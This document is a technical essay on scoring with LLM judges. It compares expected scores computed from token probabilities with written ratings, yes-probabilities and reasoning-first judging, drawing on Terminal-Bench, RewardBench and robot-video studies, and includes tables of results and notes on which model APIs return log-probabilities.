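Kwok and colleagues found the same problem in longer and more complex material. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared records of AI agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks. Written scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, while expected scores never tied. With one run per pair, expected scores were right 74.7% of the time. Written scores matched that only when averaged over 16 runs.

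The prompt includes both attempts and an instruction to write an analysis before the two scores. Unlike a judge that rates each response separately, this judge can compare the attempts directly and has already written the first score when it gives the second.

Scale length may also have contributed to the difference in ties. Most of the paper's expected-score experiments used 20 levels, while its one detailed example of written scores used five. An earlier project page by Kwok, Li and colleagues gives 1–8 as a typical scale for a standard judge.

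### What "granularity" means

Kwok and colleagues report that accuracy in identifying the successful attempt rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as "granularity", or G, increased from 1 to 20. They define G as the number of score tokens, but G = 1 can't mean a scale with one level, because that scale would give every attempt the same score and couldn't reach 73.1% accuracy.

In their introduction, they describe the experiment as increasing "the number of extracted token logits". The scale therefore probably kept its 20 levels throughout, and G was the number of most probable score tokens included in the calculation. With G = 1, only the top score counts, which is close to using the written rating. If so, the 4.4-point rise is evidence for using more of the distribution, but it doesn't show that 20 levels are better than five.

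Kwok and colleagues attribute the rise to a clearer separation between successful and failed attempts. They measure this separation as a signal-to-noise ratio, the average score gap between successful and failed attempts divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The ratio increased from 0.775 at G = 1 to 0.799 at G = 20. If the gaps were normally distributed, these ratios would correspond to accuracies of 78.1% and 78.8%, a rise of only 0.7 points.

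Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, possibly ties. Kwok and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the successful attempt gets the higher score, so a tie would count as zero instead of half a point. This makes a method with many ties look worse than it would under the measure Wang and colleagues use.

### When a tie is better than a guess

One Terminal-Bench task shows in detail what happens to ties. An agent had to make a slow database query run faster without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, it never checked the new query against the original database. Gemini 2.5 Flash's response mentioned this difference but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues compared the two attempts 100 times with each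 method.

| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, five levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected score, five levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

On the same five levels, the expected score improved accuracy by 13 points. If it was also right in the 12 runs where the written scores differed, it broke 57 of the 88 ties correctly (65%) and the other 31 wrongly. The written score, by contrast, never ranked the failed attempt higher.

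Which method is better depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. Suppose a wrong choice carries a penalty of 1 and a tie carries a penalty of c, which might reflect the expense of running a test or asking a person. Over the 100 runs, the total penalty is 88c for the written score and 31 for the expected score on five levels. The written score is better if c is below 31/88, or about 0.35. If the user has to break ties by tossing a coin, c is 0.5 and the expected score is better. These figures describe a single pair that Kwok and colleagues chose as an illustration, so the break-even point will be different elsewhere.

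The same trade-off appears when Wang and colleagues measure squared error instead of accuracy. A prediction of 1 means that the first response is better, 0 means that the second is better, and 0.5 means a tie. If people clearly prefer one response, predicting a tie gives a squared error of 0.25. A firm choice that is right with probability a has an average squared error of 1 − a, so it beats predicting a tie only if a is above 75%. None of the accuracies on tied pairs in the table above is that high.

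This explains why increasing GPT-4o's rounded mean from nine levels to 99 on RewardBench raised both its accuracy and its squared error, which went from 0.109 to 0.127. The finer scale replaced ties with firm choices that were often wrong. The unrounded expected score can avoid this, because a small gap between two scores can count as a weak preference. On MT-Bench, where Wang and colleagues also included pairs on which people disagreed, using the size of the gap gave GPT-4o a squared error of 0.097, compared with 0.145 for the written rating.

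A simpler cautious approach is to treat two expected scores as tied if they differ by less than a chosen amount. The user can then control how many uncertain pairs count as ties, whereas the number of ties in written ratings depends on the judge and the scale.

### Gains that don't come from ties

Expected scores left no ties on Terminal-Bench, so any further improvement had to come from better scores. Kwok and colleagues replaced the general question of whether an attempt was correct with three narrower ones for the judge: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether the final output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. The different questions probably added information, although averaging three scores also reduces random variation.

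In their result on robot videos, written scores from the same model reached 70.8%, 16.6 points below the expected scores. Averaging over eight runs may explain part of that gap.

### Do the scores agree with direct comparisons?

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues had judges score responses to MT-Bench and ArenaHard questions one at a time and also compare them in pairs. They then counted how often the scores contradicted the comparisons across 10,800 pairs.

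With written ratings, the scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. The plain probability-weighted sum from G-Eval lowered these rates to 15.8% and 23.2%, and the complete *TrustJudge* method lowered them to 14.9% and 22.6%. Switching from written ratings to an expected score therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the full method's improvement.

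However, breaking ties improves this measure even when it adds no information. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so separating them by coin toss would remove about half of these conflicts. We therefore can't tell from the lower conflict rate how much of the improvement is real.

*TrustJudge*'s results were less favourable against reference scores that people had checked. On the five-level scale, GPT-4o's *TrustJudge* score was closer to the reference than its written rating in 50.3% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B's was closer in 51.8%. The method made the scores more consistent with the pairwise comparisons, but for these two judges it barely brought them closer to the reference. This can happen because a tiny difference between scores can separate two responses without making either rating much more accurate.

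### No scale is best everywhere

The results so far come mostly from a few scales and from choosing between two responses. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested more scales and compared the scores with human ratings. Small judge models with 7 to 12 billion parameters rated summaries, dialogue, explanations, helpful answers and translations on scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. In most of the usable runs, the expected score had a higher Spearman correlation with the human ratings than the most probable score did.

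However, the best scale depended on the judge and the dataset. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each of the five scales came first at least once. Changing Gemma 2 9B's scale from 1–5 to 1–10 raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.14 to 0.18 on translation but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.45 on dialogue.

One solution is to choose the scale using a separate set of human ratings. Liu and colleagues tried this on 24 combinations and got an average correlation of 0.187 on new examples, compared with 0.149 for always using expected scores on 1–5 and 0.181 for always using 1–10. Those averages weight every combination equally. When datasets were weighted by size, the advantage over 1–10 was larger, at 0.167 compared with 0.100. All of these correlations are low, so these small judges were still unreliable with a well-chosen scale.

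*JudgeMoE* also provides evidence that the expected score discards useful information from the distribution over scores. It is a small model that learns from human ratings how to combine the outputs of six judges. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when its input was only the judges' most probable scores, 0.310 with only their expected scores, and 0.367 with both.

This is because very different distributions can have the same average, as in the earlier example of full certainty in a 4 and an even split between 3 and 5. The spread can indicate how difficult a response is to rate. For example, Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.24 between GPT-4o's uncertainty about which MT-Bench response was better and the disagreement among human raters. *JudgeMoE* could learn from human ratings how to use such differences, but a judge's probabilities alone don't show whether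 a wide spread should raise or lower the rating.

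## Should the judge reason first, and what if its probabilities are hidden?

Expected scores help because a judge spreads its probability over several levels of the scale. Much of that spread disappears if the judge explains itself before scoring, because the score token depends on all the text before it. Suppose an essay is well written but contains a factual error. A judge that scores it immediately might divide its probability between 5 and 8, depending on how much the error matters. If the judge first writes that the error is serious, most of the probability moves to 5, but if it starts by praising the style, most of it may move to 8. Either way, the probabilities at the score token reflect only the argument the judge happened to write.

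Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on a nine-level scale. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.82 levels without an explanation and 0.31 levels after one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

Reasoning first can leave nearly all the probability on one verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had gpt-oss-120b check claims against evidence, write its reasoning and then choose one of four verdicts, including "conflicting" for mixed evidence. Across 279 responses, the verdict it wrote always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of them, the model chose a side although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of those 57.

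A judge can be that certain even when the evidence is mixed and its own reasoning includes both sides. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving its verdict. It wrongly chose a side on 27 claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Xu concludes that the verdict token only records a decision the judge has already made in its reasoning.

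### Two sources of variance

The text a judge writes before its score is called a reasoning trace. If R is the trace and S is the score, the variance of S over repeated runs splits into two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The within-trace variance, E[Var(S | R)], is the variance of the score token's distribution for a fixed trace, averaged over traces. The between-trace variance, Var(E[S | R]), is the variance of the expected score across traces.

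In the essay example, half of the judge's traces might focus on the error and lead to a probability of 0.9 on "5" and 0.1 on "6". The other half might focus on the style and lead to 0.9 on "8" and 0.1 on "7". The expected score is 5.1 after the first kind of trace and 7.9 after the second, and the average is 6.5. The within-trace variance is 0.09 and the between-trace variance is 1.4², or 1.96, for a total of 2.05.

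A single written rating, sampled after one trace, has the full variance of 2.05. An expected score read after one trace has a variance of 1.96, because taking the expectation removes only the variance within a trace. That score will be either 5.1 or 7.9, and neither is close to 6.5. Only sampling more traces can reduce the remaining variance. Averaging over K runs divides the variance by K, so after 16 runs it is 0.123 for expected scores and 0.128 for written ratings. For this judge, using the token probabilities barely reduces the variance.

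A judge that scores immediately doesn't sample a reasoning trace, so its expected score has no variance from trace sampling. But that score may differ from the average over all the traces the judge could have written, because reasoning can uncover an error that the judge would otherwise miss.

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the explanations, so each response got a single trace. The standard deviations they report therefore cover only the variance within a trace. Some of the uncertainty in the judge's ratings may have shifted to differences between traces, which the experiment didn't sample.

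### Does an explanation improve the score?

When Wang and colleagues used the expected score, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 scoring cases. The cases covered four judges, five sets of response pairs, and scoring responses either separately or together. These are the changes in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when judges that scored each response separately stopped writing explanations:

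| Judge | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.6 | +6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.3 | +8.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | +1.7 | +10.6 |

The expected score benefited more for every judge, by 1.7 to 8.9 points. This fits the narrowing of the distribution after an explanation. The mean and the most probable score are then often nearly the same, so the expected score's advantage in the previous section shrank when the judges explained first.

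When the judges had to name the better of two responses, however, they did worse without an explanation. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral-7B fell from 73.5% to 65.5% and Llama-3.1-8B from 80.0% to 76.5%. Comparing two texts in one step seems to be too hard for these small models, so reasoning first helps them more than the loss of spread hurts them.

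Asking for two scores instead of a choice largely solved the problem. When the three small judges scored both responses in the same prompt without writing an explanation, they reached 80.4% to 81.2% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the individual scores acts as a short reasoning step.

GPT-4o's results on direct choices were mixed. Dropping the explanation raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. When ranking six or seven responses, GPT-4o did better if it wrote the ranking immediately than if it first wrote out every pairwise comparison. On RM-Bench, whose responses differ subtly, its accuracy was 69.9% with the immediate ranking and 62.4% with the comparisons first.

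These experiments are weak evidence of how well a judge can do when it reasons first. The prompts asked for a short explanation, and the team tried only one such prompt per setting and did not average any judge's scores over several reasoning traces. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, before it became common to train models to reason at length.

### Judges trained to reason

Newer models often have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, which allows a fairer test. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in both modes on three sets of response pairs. Reasoning always used more tokens. It helped most in maths and programming, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

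Their examples suggest that reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or test whether an answer was consistent. It made little difference when the better response was obvious, and it did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

Other recent tests also give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a reasoning model averaged 84.45 on a multilingual version of RewardBench, compared with 75.57 for its non-reasoning counterpart. Adding worked examples or a scoring guide to the prompt did not close the gap. But in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every Gemini, Claude and GPT judge tested was better at recognising malicious prompts with reasoning off. The reasoning was brief, limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and set to "low" for GPT.

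Reasoning therefore seems worthwhile when a judge has something to verify, such as a proof or a program. But Zhang and colleagues compared only the judges' written choices, so their results don't show whether an expected score read without reasoning would have narrowed the gap.

Reasoning doesn't always make the probabilities useless, either. In the query example from the previous section, Gemini 2.5 Flash's expected scores still usually favoured the better attempt after a written analysis. An analysis that describes one attempt as slightly better may leave several neighbouring scores plausible, whereas reasoning that settles on one of four verdicts can leave no doubt about the answer.

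### Averaging over several runs

Kwok and colleagues measured how much averaging a reasoning judge's scores over repeated runs improves its accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, the expected scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with one run and 77.5% with 16. On the robot videos, Qwen 3.6 35B improved from 81.5% with one run to 87.4% with eight, and further runs added little.

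Averaging reduces random variation but not bias. If most of a judge's traces overlook the same mistake, averaging their scores won't correct for it. As a rough estimate, if the score gaps between successful and failed attempts are normally distributed, the rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% implies that variation between runs made up about a quarter of the variance in those gaps. Even an unlimited number of runs would then raise accuracy only to about 77.7%.

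The previous section's finding that written scores needed 16 runs to match a single expected score depends on giving no credit for ties. After 16 runs, the averaged written scores still tied in 5.5% of pairs. With half credit for each tie, their accuracy would be about 77%, roughly the same as the expected score's after 16 runs. This agrees with the variance identity, since both methods approach the same average as the number of runs grows. A single expected score would be two to three percentage points less accurate than the average of 16 written scores, but would take far less computation.

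### Estimating the score from samples

Some providers return only the judge's text. The simplest substitute for an expected score is then to run the judge repeatedly and average its ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 0.8 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.18.

Comparing two responses involves two of these errors, so the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.25. If the true gap is half a point, the averages will be in the right order about 98% of the time. If it is a tenth of a point, the order will be right only about 65% of the time, and reaching 98% would take around 500 samples per response. Sampling also tends to miss rare scores. If a judge has a 1% chance of giving a very low score, 20 samples will miss it 82% of the time.

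A judge that reasons should write a new trace for each sample. Drawing 20 scores after the same trace estimates the expected score for that trace alone and misses the variance between traces. Sampling with new traces captures both that variance and the variance in scores after each trace, while a single reading of the probabilities captures only the second. Hiding the probabilities therefore loses little when a reasoning judge is nearly certain by the time it writes its score.

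### Asking for a probability or using a second model

Asking the judge to state a probability takes less compute because it needs only one run. For example, one prompt in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asks the judge to answer a question with only a number between 0 and 1. This allows finer distinctions than a five-level scale, but the number is still written text, so it can vary between runs and cluster at round values. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence was too high. Overconfidence alone doesn't spoil a ranking, but it makes the numbers unreliable as probabilities.

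Kwok and colleagues describe a third option for models such as GPT-5.5 that return no probabilities. GPT-5.5 first compares two attempts in writing and scores each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the task, both attempts and GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the program computes an expected score from Gemini's probabilities on a 20-level scale. They report that these scores were 5.2 points more accurate than GPT-5.5's own written scores after one run, and 2.1 points after 16.

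These gains also depend on giving no credit for ties. GPT-5.5's written scores tied in 10.9% of pairs after one run and 5.0% after 16, while the two-stage scores never tied. Counting each tie as half a point changes the result:

| Runs | GPT-5.5 written score, ties as wrong | GPT-5.5 written score, ties as half | Two-stage expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
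| 16 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

On this measure, adding the second model works no better than breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 80.1% of pairs when given GPT-5.5's analysis, compared with 74.7% when using its own. A strong model's reasoning can therefore improve the expected scores of a weaker judge.

The second model may also rely too heavily on the reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested a related case in which Qwen3 judges were given the reasoning that came with an answer. On one dataset, where about 36% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of all answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. In the two-stage method, the reasoning comes from another judge instead of the model that wrote the answer, but mistakes in it could mislead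 the second model in the same way.

### Which models return token probabilities?

Access to token probabilities became more restricted in 2026. Google had introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user on Google's developer forum reports that requests for probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked at first but later returned an error (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another user, J_Kvt, got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash through either of Google's interfaces, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Google deliberately leaves them out of its newer Interactions interface, according to a reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

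OpenAI returns token probabilities for some models but not others. Users in a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, tested several models with reasoning switched off. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives per position, but the same request failed with GPT-5.4-mini. Kwok and colleagues list GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that return no token probabilities.

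| Model | Alternatives per position | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | Reasoning off |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | Reasoning off |
| GPT-5.5 | None | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 | Works after a written analysis |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Preview version worked earlier |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | |

When token probabilities are available, 20 alternatives are enough for a nine-level scale. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) mentions the same limit of 20 for a commercial interface.

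Most of the evidence on Google and OpenAI comes from users' tests, and tests of older models don't establish what the newest ones allow. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example request, but says only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The safest check is a test request with the exact model, interface and reasoning setting. The program should also confirm that the reply contains probabilities, because some interfaces leave them out without returning an error.

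Open-weight models avoid these restrictions when users run them on their own hardware, but a hosting company may still withhold the probabilities. The service Xu used for the main experiments with gpt-oss-120b did not return them, so Xu repeated the test on another service with the same prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed between the two services in 62 of 279 cases (22%). Anyone who changes host to get token probabilities should therefore check the judge's accuracy again.

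## How does the probability of "yes" work as a rating?

The probability of "yes" gives a graded rating without a numerical scale, so there is no scale length to choose and no "10" for the tokenizer to split. However, the judge now decides only whether a response is good, and its probability of "yes" may not reflect how good the response is.

### From the question to a score

The question has to define what deserves a "yes". In the prompt that Girrbach and colleagues used, a good answer is relevant, helpful, safe, appropriate in tone, faithful to the instructions, and either factually correct or open about its uncertainty. A refusal doesn't count as good if a safe and helpful answer exists. The researchers ask the model for exactly one token, "yes" or "no", and read the probabilities at that position.

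Each answer can have several tokens, such as "yes", "Yes" and " yes". Gulati and Wunder, who compare this score with probes on mathematics problems, add up the probabilities for each answer and normalise:

P(yes) = Y / (Y + N)

Y is the total probability of the tokens that mean yes, and N is the total for the tokens that mean no. If a judge gives 0.56 to "yes", 0.24 to "Yes", 0.12 to "no" and 0.04 to "No", then Y is 0.80, N is 0.16 and the yes-probability, Y / (Y + N), is 0.83.

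The log-odds express the same preference on a scale with no upper or lower limit:

L = ln(Y / N), so P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Here L is ln 5, or about 1.61. If each answer has only one token, L is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total.

Girrbach and colleagues use the plain probability of "yes", so a judge that doesn't answer the question gives the same low rating as one that answers "no". Prometheus-v2 7B, which doesn't follow this prompt either, had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.07. Normalising would not fix such a judge, so Y + N needs the same check as the total probability of the score tokens.

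### From verifiers to general ratings

The method grew out of attempts to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a language model, called the verifier, to predict these labels. They read its prediction from the logit of a special token, not from a word like "yes". For each new problem, they had the verifier score 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This way, a 6-billion-parameter model solved slightly more grade-school math problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem. Because the labels depended only on the final answer, a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct.

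Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed that a model could also rate answers without verifier training. They gave it a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and called the probability it assigned to "(A)" P(True). They measured how well P(True) identified the model's own correct answers in trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, maths problems and programming. Their largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

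*Generative Verifiers* (2024) returned to training, this time with ordinary words. It trained a model to write "Yes" or "No" after the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and ranked competing solutions by the probability of "Yes". *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) applied the idea to pictures. Its measure of how well a picture matches a description, called VQAScore, is the probability that a model that can read images answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows that description.

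*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) later extended the method by using a verifier's confidence as a reward for training models in a wider range of subjects. The verifier had a reference answer to compare against. Girrbach and colleagues extended the method to any kind of text, asking about its quality without a reference answer.

### What does a yes-probability of 0.9 mean?

A 0.9 probability of "yes" could mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being correct, that its quality is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or that 90% of people would approve of it.

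Kadavath and colleagues intended P(True) to be the probability that an answer is correct, according to accepted truth. This can be tested by checking whether about 90% of the answers that score about 0.9 are correct. Scores that pass this test are called calibrated. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably calibrated but did less to improve how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

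Confidence that an answer is correct need not track its quality. Asked for the capital of Australia, a judge can be equally sure of "Canberra" and of a paragraph that also explains why the country chose it. The same problem arises when the question is whether a response is "good". Suppose the judge answers yes if the quality of a response exceeds a threshold t, and its uncertainty about the quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

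P(yes) = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a threshold of 6 on a ten-point scale. A safe, simple response with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a yes-probability of Φ(2), or 0.98. A more ambitious response with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has a yes-probability of Φ(1), or 0.84. The judge expects the ambitious response to be better but gives it the lower score. Expected scores of 7 and 8 would put them in the right order. Log-odds would not, since they are 3.8 and 1.7. In this model, the yes-probability is sure to rank responses by expected quality only if the judge is equally uncertain about all of them.

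The probability of "yes" also need not equal the share of people who would approve. A judge might be certain that 70% of readers would like a poem, and answer "yes" with a probability near 1 because most of them would. Training on individual votes could make the probability match the share. If a share q of the labels for similar responses is "yes", the usual training loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when the model's probability p equals q. If the labels instead record whether each response is correct, the same loss trains p to match the chance that a response is correct.

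Kadavath and colleagues used this principle to train a model to predict whether it could answer a question. If 20 of its 30 attempts were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task. A yes-probability should therefore be checked against real votes on similar material before it is treated as the share of people who would say yes.

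### Why the scores bunch near 0 and 1

The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. In this invented example, the log-odds rise by 3 for each extra point in the human rating.

| Human rating | Log-odds | Yes-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9526 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.999994 |

Raising the log-odds from 0 to 3 adds 0.45 to the probability, while raising them from 6 to 9 adds only 0.002. Both columns put the responses in the same order as the human ratings, so their Spearman correlation with those ratings is 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1 for the log-odds but only 0.76 for the probabilities.

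Girrbach and colleagues found that yes-probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and they attribute low Pearson correlations to this. With Qwen3 14B, the yes-probability ordered pairs of responses better than written ratings on the ten-level scale did, but its average Pearson correlation with reference ratings was lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.53. For Qwen2.5 72B the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.62, so using the yes-probability doesn't always lower the correlation substantially.

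They also point out that scaling and shifting the scores leaves their order unchanged, but it leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged too. Improving the correlation takes a nonlinear transformation, such as the log-odds, and they give correlations only for the raw probabilities. With log-odds, a single extreme value can dominate the correlation. If some human ratings are available, fitting a rising curve from the scores to those ratings is safer.

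Training with human feedback can push the probabilities further towards 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way were badly calibrated on several tasks, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. They explain that such training concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, so log-odds of 6 and 9 become 2.4 and 3.6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.97.

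### What log-odds can't restore

The order is preserved only if different probabilities are stored as different numbers. Rounded to two decimals, 0.9975 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, and no later transformation can separate them. The number format can also cause this rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the values just below 1 are 0.004 apart, so any probability with log-odds above about 6.2 becomes exactly 1. With 32-bit numbers, this happens above about 17.

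Computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1, so the probability of "no" keeps information that rounding removes from the probability of "yes". The program should therefore calculate the log-odds by subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" (ln Y − ln N). If an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, "no" may be missing for a very good response. The program can then calculate only a lower bound on the log-odds, and several of the best responses may tie.

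Keeping only the written verdict is worse, because all responses that get a "yes" tie. Even an exact probability can miss distinctions that the question doesn't cover. If the question is whether a summary is free of errors, a judge can be almost certain that the answer is "no" both for a summary with one error and for one with ten. Their log-odds may differ, but they don't necessarily reflect the number of errors, because the question is only whether there are any.

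### A comparison on robot videos

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of "True" to track how far a robot has got with a task. The model is shown the video up to a certain moment, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and is asked whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of "True", without normalising against "False". On the paper's own benchmark of successful attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.942 with the order of the moments in the video. The correlation was 0.316 for an older method, in which the same model writes a completion percentage for each frame.

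Kwok and colleagues got a very different result. On 500 videos from another dataset, with both methods using Qwen 3.6, TOPReward had a correlation of 0.565 and their expected score had a correlation of 0.966. They explain that the probability of "True" tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately, so it could no longer reflect progress. Saturation doesn't lower a rank correlation by itself, but it does if rounding creates ties or if the tiny remaining differences are mostly noise.

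The two methods differed in other ways. The expected score used a 20-level scale, which can express partial progress, and averaged five runs. TOPReward took one reading per moment and asked whether the task was complete, so the correct answer was "no" until the end.

The format of the prompt may have mattered even more. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Chen and colleagues added such a template, Qwen3-VL-8B's average correlation on three datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires a template, scored 0.430 with TOPReward and 0.572 with written percentages. Kwok and colleagues don't state whether they used a template.

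Other results also suggest that TOPReward was not working as it had in the original experiments. The correlation for Robometer-4B, a model trained to score robot videos, fell from 0.858 on Chen and colleagues' benchmark to 0.780 in the later test. The new dataset may have been harder, but TOPReward's drop was almost five times as large. In the original experiments, the average log-probability of "True" for one set of successful videos was −1.68, or a probability of about 0.19, which is far from saturated.

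A correlation with time is also weak evidence that a score measures progress on the right task, since any score that rose steadily as the video went on would have a correlation of 1. Chen and colleagues checked for this by pairing the successful videos with instructions for other tasks, which lowered the average log-probability from −1.68 to −5.04.

Kwok and colleagues compared TOPReward with an expected score averaged over eight runs, using pairs of robot videos. TOPReward was right in 74.7% of pairs, 12.7 percentage points below the expected score, and the averaging accounts for almost half of that gap. Some of the rest may come from the prompt, because Kwok and colleagues' standard prompt shows the judge both attempts together, while TOPReward scores each video alone. Their system clearly beat TOPReward as they ran it, but too much else differed for the test to show that expected scores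 track progress better than yes-probabilities in general.

### Averaging over several questions

One way to get a more graded score is to ask several narrower questions and average the answers:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ) / k

Here Pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for question i. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average is the expected share of questions whose true answer is "yes", even if the questions overlap. When every probability is close to 0 or 1, averaging five questions still gives about six distinct levels, from none satisfied to all five, while a single question gives two.

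With one question, it makes no difference to the ranking whether the program uses probabilities or log-odds. With several, it can. Suppose a judge answers five questions about each of two summaries:

| Summary | Five yes-probabilities | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.79 | 2.53 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.73 |

Summary A almost certainly fails one question. Averaging probabilities ranks B first, but averaging log-odds ranks A first because the model's extreme confidence that A passes the other four questions outweighs that failure. Averaging probabilities is better for estimating how many requirements a response meets. If every requirement is essential, the lowest of the five probabilities is more informative than either average.

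Some metrics for image generation ask several yes-or-no questions about each image. *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (2024) has ChatGPT turn an image description into questions whose answers should all be "yes", with more questions for longer descriptions. Counting the "yes" answers gives a graded score but ignores how confident each answer was. *DEPICT* (2026) uses the answer probabilities instead. It answers each question once from the image and once from the description, and the second answer shows what a faithful image should contain. For the description "a street with no cars", for example, the right answer to "Are there any cars?" is "no". *DEPICT* also keeps VQAScore's single question about the whole image as a separate part of the score.

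Chen and colleagues combined two questions to detect whether a robot had succeeded. From the first, they calculated how much the log-odds of "True" rose between the start and end of the video. From the second, which asked directly about the whole video, they took the log-odds of "Yes". They standardised each number by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that neither would dominate, and then added the two. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.930 for Robometer-4B. They give no AUROC for either part alone, so the benefit of combining them is unclear.

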